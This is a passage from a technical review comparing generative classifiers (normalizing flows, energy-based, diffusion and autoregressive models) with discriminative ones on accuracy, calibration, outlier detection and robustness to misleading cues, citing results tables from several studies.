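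A flow seems unsuited to this objective because it can reconstruct X exactly from Z, which makes I(X,Z) infinite for continuous inputs. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with a very small standard deviation σ to each image before it enters the flow, so that the latent vector no longer determines the original image exactly.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Write I(X,Z) as the uncertainty about z minus the uncertainty that remains once the original image is known. The model estimates the first part as the average of −log p(z).
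2. Only the added noise causes the remaining uncertainty. For small σ, the flow stretches this noise almost linearly, so its entropy is log |det J(x)| + D log σ plus a constant.
3. Subtract the second part from the first. This leaves −log p(z) − log |det J(x)|, which is the ordinary NLL of the image, and a constant that depends only on σ and D.
4. Estimate I(Y,Z) as log C plus the average of log p(y|x).

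Dropping the constants leaves

−log p(x) − β log p(y|x).

A flow discards information about an image by stretching the noise until it hides small differences between images. This stretching improves the image's likelihood by raising the determinant term. The Gaussians in latent space limit the stretching, because points far from every centre have low density.

At β = 1, the loss is ordinary maximum likelihood. Ardizzone and colleagues report their settings as γ = β/D, so maximum likelihood corresponds to γ ≈ 0.0003 on CIFAR-10. At γ = 1, the label has a weight of 3,072, compared with 3,073 in the reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues.

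This weight restores the repulsion between classes that maximum likelihood lacks. In the earlier example with centres at 0 and 4, the wrong centre exerted no net force on a point of the first class at z = 2 under maximum likelihood. At γ = 1, the input term still pulls the point towards that centre with strength 1, but the label term pushes it away with strength 3,072.

The added noise seems to matter mainly for the derivation. Performance did not depend on σ once σ was below about a quarter of the step between neighbouring brightness levels, and flows usually add some noise to the pixels anyway.

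### Accuracy, calibration and outlier detection on CIFAR-10

Ardizzone and colleagues trained the same invertible network with different losses and compared it with a ResNet of similar design. When a well-calibrated model makes predictions with 70% confidence, for example, 70% of them are correct. The calibration error in the table is the geometric mean of three measures, in percent, and lower is better. The outlier score is the AUROC, in percent, of a typical-set test on single images, given as the geometric mean over four sets of outliers.

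| Training | Classification error | Bits per dimension | Calibration error | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, images only (γ = 0) | – | 4.80 | – | 74.5 |
| Flow, likelihood alone | 61.75% | 4.81 | 12.6 | 73.9 |
| Flow, γ = 1 | 10.27% | 5.25 | 1.3 | 68.8 |
| Flow, classification term alone | 8.72% | 17.27 | 4.0 | 61.3 |
| Invertible network as an ordinary classifier | 9.22% | – | 4.2 | – |
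| ResNet | 6.51% | – | 6.2 | – |

Raising γ to 1 removed most of the classification errors but increased the images' negative log-likelihood by 0.44 bits per dimension, or about 1,350 bits per image. By the rough estimate used earlier for the reweighted flow, the label term fell by about 2 bits. These changes would increase the maximum-likelihood loss, but they reduce the loss at γ = 1 because it includes the image term per dimension, so the increase is only 0.44 bits.

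The flow's error rate at γ = 1 was still 3.8 percentage points higher than the ResNet's. Most of the difference probably comes from the invertible architecture, since the same network trained as an ordinary classifier was 2.7 points worse than the ResNet.

The size of the improvement in calibration depends on the measure. The expected calibration error, the most common of the three measures, was 0.54% at γ = 1 and 0.76% for the ResNet. The composite score shows a larger difference because the other two measures give more weight to confidence levels that occur rarely.

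The density check became worse at detecting outliers as the label's weight rose, and it worked best for the flow trained without labels. The posterior improved, however. The table below shows the AUROC of the density check and how much higher the entropy of the class probabilities was on outliers than on ordinary test images.

| Outliers | Density, likelihood alone | Density, γ = 1 | Entropy rise, likelihood alone | Entropy rise, γ = 1 | Entropy rise, ResNet |
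|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with altered colours | 70.7 | 78.8 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Coloured line drawings | 83.3 | 67.3 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 with added noise | 91.0 | 77.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 55.8 | 54.6 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

The two checks detect different problems. The density check detects added noise fairly well, while the class probabilities hardly change. On ImageNet photographs, the density check is little better than chance, but the class probabilities become clearly less certain. Some of these photographs show dogs and other CIFAR-10 classes, so no detector should be expected to reject them all.

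The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100. Training on likelihood alone gave an error of 97.9%, barely better than guessing among 100 classes. At γ = 0.1, the error fell to 42.6%, compared with 29.3% for the ResNet, and the outlier score fell from 70.3 to 68.3.

### Opposite verdicts on nearly the same loss

Fetaya and colleagues concluded that likelihood-based modelling and robust classification may be fundamentally at odds, whereas Ardizzone and colleagues concluded that their flow combined good uncertainty estimates and outlier detection with nearly the accuracy of standard networks. Both studies gave the label practically the same weight, so the weight cannot explain why their conclusions differ or why the reweighted flow reached only 83.2% accuracy when the bottleneck flow reached 89.7%. The studies used different networks and training schedules, and Ardizzone and colleagues trained for three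 times as many epochs.

The studies also used the likelihood for different tasks. Fetaya and colleagues used it to find adversarial examples, wrong labels and blends of two photographs. Ardizzone and colleagues measured calibration and the detection of the four kinds of outliers above. They explicitly excluded adversarial attacks and did not score pixel blends or wrong labels. They created gradual transitions between two photographs by blending latent positions, and used these images to judge how realistic the transitions looked.

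The favourable results therefore don't contradict the failures. Fetaya and colleagues had already used the reweighted loss for the digits on photographic backgrounds, and their model assigned blends a higher likelihood than the originals despite its 98% accuracy. There is little reason to expect a different result from a bottleneck flow with the same label weight.

Label smoothing, which Ardizzone and colleagues used in the bottleneck study, would make wrong labels even harder to find by joint likelihood. They used it because, with such a large label weight, the class centres kept drifting apart and made training unstable. In the usual form of label smoothing, their setting gives each training image's own class a target probability of 95.5% and every other class 0.5%. The target odds are therefore 191 to 1, so a wrong label should add about 7.6 bits, less than half of the 19.9 bits considered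 earlier.

Bottleneck flows may be more useful for studying natural ambiguity. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Assent and Iosifidis, 2021) moves an image's latent position from the average of one class towards that of another, until it is equally far from both. Running the flow backwards then produces an image to which the model assigns equal probability of belonging to either class. The paper uses such images of digits and faces to explain the classifier's decisions. Asking people to label them would show whether the model's uncertainty matches human uncertainty.

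### A generative classifier for ImageNet

*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) applies the bottleneck loss to full-size ImageNet photographs. Each image has 150,528 values, and each of the 1,000 classes has its own centre in a latent space of the same size. Storing every centre separately would take about 150 million parameters, so the model builds most of each centre from 128 shared vectors. A prediction takes about twice as much computation as one from ResNet-50, the standard network used for comparison.

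Their β corresponds to γ in the CIFAR-10 study because they also average the image term over dimensions. At β = 1, the label therefore has a weight of about 150,000. The last column of the table is the average AUROC for detecting 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

| β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Corruption detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.59 | 77.5 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 75.6 |
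| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 73.6 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 65.9 |
| Classification term alone | 76.3% | 47.01 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | – |

(The paper gives 67.9 as the average at β = 1, but its scores for the separate corruptions average 75.6.)

Giving the label more weight again improved accuracy and weakened the density check. The fit also worsened far more than on CIFAR-10. Between β = 0 and β = 1, it worsened by about 260,000 bits per image, although the label carries at most 10 bits.

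Mackowiak and colleagues distinguish four meanings of robustness, and their model did well on only some of them:

- **Accuracy on corrupted images:** The generative classifiers did worse than ResNet-50. At β = 2, the mean corruption error was 92.5, compared with 78.2 for the ResNet (lower is better).
- **Uncertainty on corrupted images:** Entropy rose more than it did for the ResNet, by 1.75 compared with 1.51 at β = 2.
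- **Detection by density:** At β = 2, the AUROC was about 95 or higher for noise, fog and reduced contrast, but only 31 for snow and 44 for changes in brightness.
- **Resistance to attack:** An attacker had to change the image about twice as much as for the ResNet.

The scores for snow and brightness are worse than chance. The flow trained without labels scored somewhat higher, at 38 for snow and 45 for brightness, but still worse than chance, so the label's weight is not the main cause. The high score for reduced contrast is more encouraging for blends, which also lose contrast. Mackowiak and colleagues reject images with unusually high or low likelihoods, whereas Fetaya and colleagues rejected only those with low likelihoods. Rejecting both might therefore catch some blends, although blending lowers contrast only moderately and adds edges.

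Mackowiak and colleagues used gradient-based attacks, including some designed to fool the density check. On CIFAR-10, an attack of this type rarely fooled both Fetaya and colleagues' classifier and their detector, but a search between two real images always did. A model that resists gradient attacks may therefore still be vulnerable in the region between classes.

Mackowiak and colleagues did not test blends or wrong labels, but they did show individual photographs for which the model was uncertain between two similar classes. For example, the centres for "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" are so close together that the expected uncertainty when choosing between them is about 20%. That may be reasonable on average for the two classes, but it doesn't show that the model and people are uncertain about the same photographs.

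### Hybrid and energy-based models

A hybrid model combines a density for the image with a separate classifier on shared features. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, put a linear classifier on the latent vector of a flow. The joint likelihood is then

log p(x,y) = log p(y|z) + log p(z) + log |det J(x)|.

Papamakarios and colleagues point out that this takes little more computation than an ordinary pass through the network. The posterior can have the same form as in a flow with one Gaussian per class, because Gaussians with a shared covariance lead to a linear classifier. But p(z) no longer needs a separate region for each class. If it is a single Gaussian, it has no low-density gap between classes that could be used to detect inputs that blend them.

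Nalisnick and colleagues report that their model is about as accurate as purely predictive models and also models density well. Their main applications are outlier detection and learning from partly labelled data, not detecting blended or mislabelled inputs. Fetaya and colleagues see the same work as further evidence that improving accuracy lowers likelihood.

Energy-based models avoid the invertible architecture. Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, introduced the joint energy-based models described earlier, in which an ordinary classifier's logits represent log p(x,y) up to an unknown constant. Summing over the classes gives

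log p(x) = log(sum over classes of e^logit) − constant.

Adding 5 to every logit for an image leaves an ordinary classifier's probabilities unchanged, but in the energy-based model it makes the image about 150 (e⁵) times as likely.

The objective is again the joint likelihood, with no extra weight on the label. The unknown constant cannot be computed, so training estimates the gradient of log p(x). Each update raises the density of real images and lowers the density of images sampled from the model. Sampling repeatedly changes an image in the direction that raises its density, adding a little random noise at each step. The estimate is a difference between two network outputs rather than an exact sum over thousands of pixels, so the image term may dominate the updates less than in a flow, even though the label contributes no more to the exact likelihood.

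The sampling can make training slow and unstable. *JEM++* (2021) keeps the same objective but aims to make training faster and more stable. Without the normalizing constant, these models have no exact score in bits per dimension, so their fit cannot be compared directly with a flow's. A density threshold still works in principle, because the constant is the same for every image.

More recent work still adjusts the balance between the two terms. In 2026, Chang Ortega and colleagues compared energy-based models with human votes, which is the most direct test in this section of a model's posterior on naturally ambiguous photographs. They rescaled the two terms before weighting them, so their weights are not comparable with γ. DELTA, a 2026 method for training diffusion models on noisy labels, also adds a separate classification term to its generative loss.

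### Class densities on a classifier's outputs

Modelling something much smaller than an image can also give the label more influence. *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (Wang, 2020) freezes a trained network and feeds its logits into a small additional network, which learns a representation with one Gaussian per class. The loss raises an example's density under the correct class, lowers it under the wrong ones and encourages the representation to preserve the information in the logits.

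The classifier rejects an input if its log-density under the predicted class is too low. Wang set a threshold for each class so that 1% of the correctly classified training images fell below it. With ResNet-18, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, almost the same as before the conversion. The classifier rejected 4.1% of ordinary test images and 98.4% of the house numbers in SVHN. Flows trained on pixels usually assign higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images.

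Class densities can be more useful here partly because the dimension is low. In a Gaussian with d dimensions, the log-density of typical examples has a standard deviation of √(d/2) nats, which is 39 nats for 3,072 dimensions but 2.2 nats for ten. A wrong label that lowers the log-density by 13.7 nats would be easy to detect in ten dimensions, but hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the pixel likelihoods of real images.

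The same calculation is more favourable for blends. With class centres 8 apart, a point halfway between two typical examples is 5.5 nats less likely than either in ten dimensions, whereas it was 760 nats more likely in 3,072. But a blend of two photographs may not have logits halfway between theirs, so the calculation doesn't show that Wang's model would reject it.

Wang tested corrupted images, adversarial examples and images of house numbers, but did not test blended images or wrong labels. On corrupted images, a ResNeXt classifier's average accuracy rose from 72.4% to 93.5% when counting only the images it accepted, but it rejected almost half of them. The adversarial examples came from a standard attack on the classifier, and Wang did not test an attacker who also tried to evade the rejection rule.

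Lee et al. and Chaudhry et al. used wrong labels in their experiments with Gaussians on a network's features, described earlier. But their methods compare classes for the same image, whereas Wang's applies a density threshold.

A density of features cannot reveal anything that the original classifier discards. If two images produce the same logits, Wang's model gives them the same density, even if one looks nothing like the training data.

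### Class densities from adversarial training

*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) drops the likelihood objective and trains one network for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each network learns to give high outputs to images of its own class and low outputs to others. During training, an adversarial attack slightly alters the images from other classes to raise the network's output as much as possible. Yin interprets the output as the log-density of the class plus an unknown constant, and assigns each image to the class with the highest output. The constants could differ between classes, but estimating them raised accuracy only from 88.12% to 88.15%.

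The classifier resisted large attacks slightly better than a discriminative network trained against adversarial examples. With changes of length up to 0.5, its accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 70.2%. Without an attack, it was less accurate than the discriminative network, at 88.1% compared with 90.8%. The exact figures may be optimistic because Yin chose when to stop training by looking at the test set.

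Calling the outputs densities is also questionable. If the attacker made no changes, the best possible output for class k would be

log p(x|k) − log(average density of x under the other classes).

This is a ratio of densities, so variation shared by all classes cancels, as it does in the posterior. A wrong label should be much easier to detect from these outputs than from a flow's joint likelihood. But the ratio does not show whether the image is unusual, because an image can be very unlikely under every class and still fit one far better than the others. The attacks during training may counteract this by lowering the outputs around images from other classes. Yin's main tests measured accuracy under attack and the quality of generated images, so they do not show how the outputs respond to blends and wrong labels.

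## Whether diffusion and autoregressive classifiers fail in the same way

Diffusion classifiers share some, but not all, of the failures of the 2020 flow models. One diffusion classifier, trained for likelihood on CIFAR-10, classifies almost as well as an ordinary network and gives blended images a lower likelihood than real ones. But it gives blurred images a higher likelihood than sharp ones, and small adversarial changes make it fail completely. Both diffusion and autoregressive classifiers are more robust than discriminative ones to some misleading cues, but this doesn't make their densities better at detecting bad inputs.

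### A score-based classifier on CIFAR-10

Zimmermann and colleagues used a diffusion model that learns the score, the gradient of the log-density of noised images. A differential equation gradually turns an image into Gaussian noise. The deterministic version of this equation is invertible, so the model works like a flow with infinitely many layers that each make a tiny change. The log-density again follows from a change of variables, but an integral along the path from image to noise replaces the determinant term.

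Training a separate model for each class was unstable and led to overfitting, because each model had only a tenth of the data. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a single network that takes the label as an extra input.

The loss is a weighted sum of denoising errors at different noise levels, with no classification term. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) proves that one weighting makes this sum an upper bound on the NLL. Zimmermann and colleagues used this weighting. They say it minimises KL(model‖data), but a bound on the NLL corresponds to KL(data‖model).

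Minimising the bound does not quite maximise the likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proves that matching the score is not enough to maximise the likelihood under the deterministic version of the equation, which is the likelihood that Zimmermann and colleagues computed. The difference seems to have done little harm, because the model still fitted CIFAR-10 far better than the flows did.

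| Model | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Likelihood alone | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Flow | Reweighted | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| PixelCNN++ | Likelihood alone | 25.48% | 3.05 |
| Score-based model | Likelihood bound | 95.04% | 3.11 |
| WideResNet | Discriminative | 95.42% | – |

Zimmermann and colleagues blended 500 pairs of images in 24 proportions. The blends had a lower average log-likelihood than the original images, whereas Fetaya and colleagues had found a slight rise. The choice of pairs cannot explain this difference, because Fetaya and colleagues used only images that had passed their density check. This raised the likelihood of the originals and made it harder for the blends to exceed it.

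A lower average score does not guarantee that a threshold can detect blends, and Zimmermann and colleagues do not report a detection rate. If the standard deviation of scores between images were 0.58 bits per dimension, as estimated for the reweighted flow, a drop of 0.3 bits per dimension would give an AUROC of only 0.64. An AUROC of 0.9 would require a drop of about 1.05.

These results refute the claim that likelihood training by itself causes low accuracy and the assignment of high likelihood to blended images. The label still accounted for at most 3.32 of about 9,550 bits per image, yet the network learned to use it without any extra weight. A better fit to the images can't fully explain the score-based model's results either, because PixelCNN++ fitted them slightly better and classified them far worse. The architecture and the way the class enters the model must matter too. But the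 score-based model differed from the flow in its network, training procedure and fit, so the comparison can't show which difference was decisive.

### Corrupted and attacked images

Zimmermann and colleagues measured classification accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 test images, such as noisy, blurred or foggy ones. The score-based model reached 76.2%, compared with 74.4% for the WideResNet. Without the three kinds of noise, which one might expect a denoising model to handle well, the score-based model reached 75.7% and the WideResNet 80.2%. They did not test whether the density can detect images from outside CIFAR-10.

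The likelihoods were a poor indicator of these errors. Blur, fog and JPEG compression lowered accuracy but raised the likelihood, so a check that rejects only low-likelihood images would be more likely to reject many originals than their corrupted versions. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that natural images have little energy in fine detail, so smoothing raises the likelihood of any image.

That account is incomplete, because it also predicts a higher likelihood for blends. Averaging two unrelated images halves the variance at every level of detail, just as blur reduces it in fine detail. In this model, something else about a blend, perhaps its overlapping edges, must lower the likelihood by more than the loss of contrast raises it.

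Adversarial attacks reduced accuracy to 0% on the 216 images tested, both when each colour value could change by up to 8/255 and when the total change could have a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues reasonably conclude that high likelihoods for blends cannot explain this weakness, since their model does not assign them. The attacks only tried to change the predicted class, so the experiment doesn't show whether a density check would have rejected the altered images.

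### Classifying an image by removing noise

Most later diffusion classifiers avoid solving a differential equation and compare denoising errors instead. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use the following procedure:

1. Choose a noise level t from 1 to 1,000 and draw random Gaussian noise ε.
2. Mix the image with the noise to form x_t = √a_t x + √(1 − a_t) ε, where a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases.
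3. For each class, give the network x_t, t and the class, and let it predict ε.
4. Compute the squared error of each prediction.
5. Repeat with other noise levels and samples, average the errors for each class, and choose the class with the lowest average.

With a text-to-image model, a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" takes the place of the class. The procedure needs no further training, but it is slow because the network runs for every class and every noise sample. For photographs of 37 pet breeds, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested each breed with 25 noise samples, then tested only the best five with another 225. This reduced the number of network evaluations per image from 9,250 to 2,050, but each image still took 18 seconds. An ImageNet photograph, with 1,000 possible classes, took about 1,000 seconds.

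#### The same noise for every class

The error depends much more on the noise sample than on the class. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog and the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed", another white breed. The errors varied greatly between noise samples, but the difference in error between the two prompts was much more stable. The researchers therefore use the same noise samples and levels for every class.

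Suppose each error has a standard deviation of 50, and the correct class has an average error 1 lower than the wrong class. With separate noise for each class, it takes about 45,000 samples to separate the averages by three standard errors. If shared noise gives the two errors a correlation of 0.998, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 3.2, and 90 samples are enough.

Like the posterior check for wrong labels, the comparison cancels variation that the classes share, whereas a threshold on the average error itself would leave that variation in.

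#### The weights in the training loss

The average error is not a true bound on the NLL. With fixed variances, the bound for an image of class y has the form

sum over t of w_t × (average squared error at noise level t) + a small term for the last denoising step + a constant,

where the weights w_t depend on how quickly the noise increases. The usual training loss leaves out the small last term and replaces every w_t by 1, because equal weights produce better-looking images.

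This change greatly reduces the weight given to fine detail. In a common schedule, the share of new noise at each step rises evenly from 0.01% to 2%. The likelihood bound then weights an error at step 2 between 50 and 110 times as heavily as the same error at step 500, depending on how the model sets its variances. At step 2, the image is almost clean, so only its finest detail is hard to separate from the noise. By step 500, most of that detail is gone, and the network has to rely on broader structure.

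Equal weights can help classification in a similar way to the reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues, by reducing the influence of detail that has little to do with the class, but they do not add a classification term. When Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues classified the pets using only one noise level, accuracy was highest near step 500.

They also compared the two sets of weights on a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. With equal weights, accuracy was 77.5% for images of 256 × 256 pixels and 79.1% for 512 × 512. With the weights of the likelihood bound, accuracy fell to 71.6% and 74.0%. This supports the idea that fine detail outweighs the evidence about the class, but it isn't a fair test of likelihood training, because the network had learned its noise predictions with equal weights. The model of Zimmermann and colleagues shows that a network trained with likelihood weights can classify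 well.

Training on separate noise levels may also help a likelihood-trained diffusion model learn the classes. At high noise levels, the label accounts for a larger share of what the network can still predict, so the class signal may be easier to learn than in a flow, which has to model all the detail at once. Neither study tested this explanation.

The ImageNet results also show that a generative model can compete with discriminative networks without a classification term. At the higher resolution, the diffusion model was slightly more accurate than ResNet-101 (77.7%) and slightly less accurate than the best vision transformer in the comparison (81.2%). On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, it reached 30.2%, compared with 20.8% for that transformer. Some of this lead may arise because ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which puts similar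 discriminative networks at a disadvantage. The diffusion model had no comparable advantage on two other collections of shifted images.

### Accuracy when a misleading cue stops working

Li, Kumar and Pathak tested generative classifiers on five datasets in which a classifier can learn a shortcut. In Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds usually appear against water and land birds against land. For three of the datasets, including Waterbirds, they measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and cue that the classifier handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. For Camelyon, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, they measured accuracy on a hospital absent from the training data. For FMoW, which contains satellite images, they used images from a later period and measured accuracy in the region where the classifier did worst.

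They trained diffusion models for the four image datasets and an autoregressive model for CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments. They compared these with standard discriminative training and with three methods designed to reduce the use of shortcuts.

| Dataset | Shifted or worst group, standard | Best of the three other methods | Generative | Ordinary test data, standard | Ordinary test data, generative |
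|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The generative classifiers did best on every shifted test, and on ordinary test data for three of the five datasets. Their lead over the best alternative ranged from half a percentage point on CelebA to 46.5 points on Waterbirds.

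The diffusion models worked on compressed images. An encoder reduced each image from 196,608 colour values to 4,096 numbers, which removed much of the fine detail that a pixel model has to learn. The encoder had also learned from other images, so Li, Kumar and Pathak removed that advantage by replacing it with a simple compression method fitted separately to each dataset. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice the result for standard training, while accuracy on images from the new hospital in Camelyon rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. The simple method also kept only four numbers for each patch of 192 colour values, so neither version shows how a likelihood model of all the pixels would perform.

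Model size does not seem to explain the results. The diffusion network had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 had 26 million, but larger ResNets did not improve accuracy on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the generative model was smaller than the standard discriminative one.

#### Two ways to write the same joint likelihood

An autoregressive text classifier works like PixelCNN++, with tokens (words or parts of words) in place of colour values. It puts a class token before the text, predicts each text token from all the tokens before it, and chooses the class that makes the text most likely.

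On CivilComments, Li, Kumar and Pathak also trained two versions of the same architecture with the class token at the end. They trained one to predict only the class from the text, and the other to predict both the text and the class.

| What the model learns | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The class, given the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the class | 91.7% | 35.4% |
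| The text, given the class | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Li, Kumar and Pathak conclude that learning to predict the text doesn't in itself help the classifier. If every token has equal weight, the second version maximises the joint log-likelihood, log p(x) + log p(y|x). The third version maximises log p(x|y), which differs from this only by the log class prior. Two models with essentially the same maximum-likelihood objective therefore ended up with very different accuracies.

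The order in which the model predicts the text and the class can explain the difference. When the class comes last, the model predicts it directly, with a separate term in the loss, and the text predictions cannot depend on it. When the class comes first, the model can learn how it relates to the text only by slightly improving its text predictions. With two classes, those improvements add up to at most 1 bit per comment.

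The gain of about 26 points in worst-group accuracy is specific to this architecture. The standard discriminative model, which reads the whole comment at once, reached 53.3%, only 8 points below the generative classifier.

Part of the trade-off may also come from the class prior. Li, Kumar and Pathak include the prior in their general algorithm, but they describe the text classifier as choosing the class by likelihood alone. Most comments in the dataset are not toxic, so leaving out the prior would make the classifier label more comments as toxic. This would lower overall accuracy but could raise accuracy on groups of toxic comments.

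#### Gradients during training

Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the robustness to a steadier training signal. A discriminative classifier's gradient on an example shrinks as the classifier becomes confident in the correct class. At 99.9% confidence, the gradient with respect to that class's logit has a magnitude of only 0.001. A shortcut that works for most examples can therefore leave little gradient for learning anything better from them.

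They measured the gradients for CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the gradient for majority examples soon fell almost to zero. The gradient for minority examples started high but eventually declined too. In the generative model, the two groups' gradients stayed similar and grew slightly during training.

The measurement shows that the generative model keeps learning from both groups, but not what it learns. Most of its loss comes from modelling the wording of the comments, so large gradients may have little to do with whether a comment is toxic. Flows trained by maximum likelihood also have to keep modelling the whole input, and they learned the classes poorly.

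### When each approach wins in a Gaussian example

Li, Kumar and Pathak also used artificial data to study which approach is more robust. The label y is either −1 or +1, and the input has three parts:

- **Core feature:** Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- **Misleading feature:** yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest, where B sets its size.
- **Noise features:** about a thousand values that are unrelated to the label.

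The generative classifier fits one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance matrix, as in the model of stars and galaxies. The discriminative classifier is logistic regression with no penalty on large weights.

With σ = 0.15, the generative classifier and logistic regression had similar overall accuracy, but the generative classifier did much better on the minority examples, where the misleading feature points to the wrong class. The generative classifier gave that feature almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression relied on it until trained on thousands. With σ = 0.6, logistic regression was better both overall and on the minority examples.

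A calculation with unlimited data and B = 1 suggests why. The generative classifier weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. The misleading feature has class means of −0.8 and 0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so it contributes 4.4 nats towards the class it indicates. At σ = 0.15, a typical value of the core feature contributes 89 nats, so the misleading feature has little effect. At σ = 0.6, the core feature contributes only 5.6 nats, and the classifier misclassifies about 37% of the minority.

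The misleading feature should contribute log 9, or 2.2 nats, because it indicates the correct class nine times out of ten. The Gaussian model doubles this because it treats a feature with only two values as Gaussian. Logistic regression can learn the correct weight and misclassifies only 16% of the minority. As in Ng and Jordan's analysis, the generative classifier does worse than logistic regression when data is plentiful because its model of the inputs is wrong.

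With only 32 training examples, the noise features also matter. Li, Kumar and Pathak varied the strength of the noise and the size of the misleading feature. When the noise was strong, the generative classifier did better on both ordinary and shifted data, because logistic regression overfitted the noise. When it was weak, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression could be better on ordinary data and the generative classifier on shifted data. They place Waterbirds and FMoW in the strong-noise region, CelebA and CivilComments in the intermediate region, and Camelyon on the border between the two.

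The example is too simple to predict which approach will perform better on a new dataset, since nobody can measure B or the strength of the noise directly in photographs. It does show that generative classifiers rely more on features that agree consistently with the label, and that this helps only if the core features are consistent enough.

### Why robustness to cues does not make density useful

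A classifier avoids a misleading cue by comparing classes on the same input, which cancels most of the variation between inputs. A density check makes no such comparison, so the variation remains and the cue can still mislead it.

Li, Kumar and Pathak give a construction that separates the two abilities completely. Take any generative classifier with equal priors and replace each class density by

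λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) q(x),

where q is the same for every class. The difference between two class densities is now λ times what it was, so the classifier still makes the same choices. But q can be anything. If it is the distribution of pixel blends and λ is 0.01, the model generates blends 99% of the time and still has exactly the same accuracy. Its robustness to misleading cues doesn't change either, although its confidence can fall sharply.

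Trained models show a weaker version of this separation. On CelebA, a diffusion model reached about 90% mean per-class accuracy while its generated portraits still had obvious flaws. Further training lowered its denoising loss on new images and raised its accuracy. But when Fetaya and colleagues changed the weight of the label in their 2020 flows, better likelihood came with lower accuracy. Fit and accuracy can therefore improve together, but neither guarantees that the density can be used to reject an unusual image.

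### Calibration, ambiguity and wrong labels

The denoising errors of a diffusion classifier are not calibrated class probabilities. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues convert them to probabilities by applying Bayes' rule as if each class's average error were a negative log-likelihood, but weighting all timesteps equally has already changed the scale of the errors. If one class has an average error 0.01 lower than another, the formula favours it by odds of only 1.01 to 1, however reliably its error is lower.

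Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, rescaled the errors with a constant before converting them to probabilities. They also measured confidence by the number of network evaluations needed before one class clearly won, and this measure was fairly well calibrated, again with a correction fitted afterwards. Neither result shows that the uncorrected likelihoods give reliable probabilities.

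In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025), Favero, Saremi and colleagues measure uncertainty by counting votes instead. Each of 501 noise samples counts as one vote for the class with the lower error, and a nearly even split indicates uncertainty. They tested this on chest X-rays, with or without fluid around the lungs, and on photographs of skin lesions that might be melanoma.

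A fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, classified 85.0% of the X-rays and 94.8% of the lesions correctly, while the best discriminative networks reached 91.6% and 95.9%. After Favero and colleagues removed the 45% of images with the most divided votes, the diffusion model's accuracy rose to 95% on X-rays and 100% on lesions, so the votes help identify likely errors. But a 60% share of the votes doesn't necessarily mean a 60% probability, and Favero and colleagues did not report a calibration error or compare the votes with disagreement among doctors.

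*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of text classifiers, all trained from scratch, on nine datasets. In a detailed test on film reviews with five levels of sentiment, the discriminative model was well calibrated at every training-set size. The autoregressive model had an accuracy advantage only when it was large and had little data, which matches the pattern Ng and Jordan found. Larger models were not generally better calibrated.

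Calibration may be especially difficult for long texts, because small errors add up over the tokens, as they do over the colour values in PixelCNN++. The film reviews in one of the nine datasets average about 314 tokens. If a model favours the wrong class by 0.05 nats per token, the total for an average review is 15.7 nats, or odds of more than six million to one in favour of that class. For a sentence of 25 tokens, the same bias gives odds of only 3.5 to 1. Kasa and colleagues did not test how length affects calibration, although their datasets would allow it.

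Robustness to misleading cues also did not carry over to damaged text. When Kasa and colleagues replaced random words, the largest autoregressive model lost a tenth of its performance at 28.9% replacement, and the discriminative model did so at 32.2%. When they deleted words, the same loss occurred at 37.8% and 51.1% deletion, respectively. A text diffusion model tolerated slightly more damage than either, losing a tenth of its performance at 35.6% replacement and 54.4% deletion.

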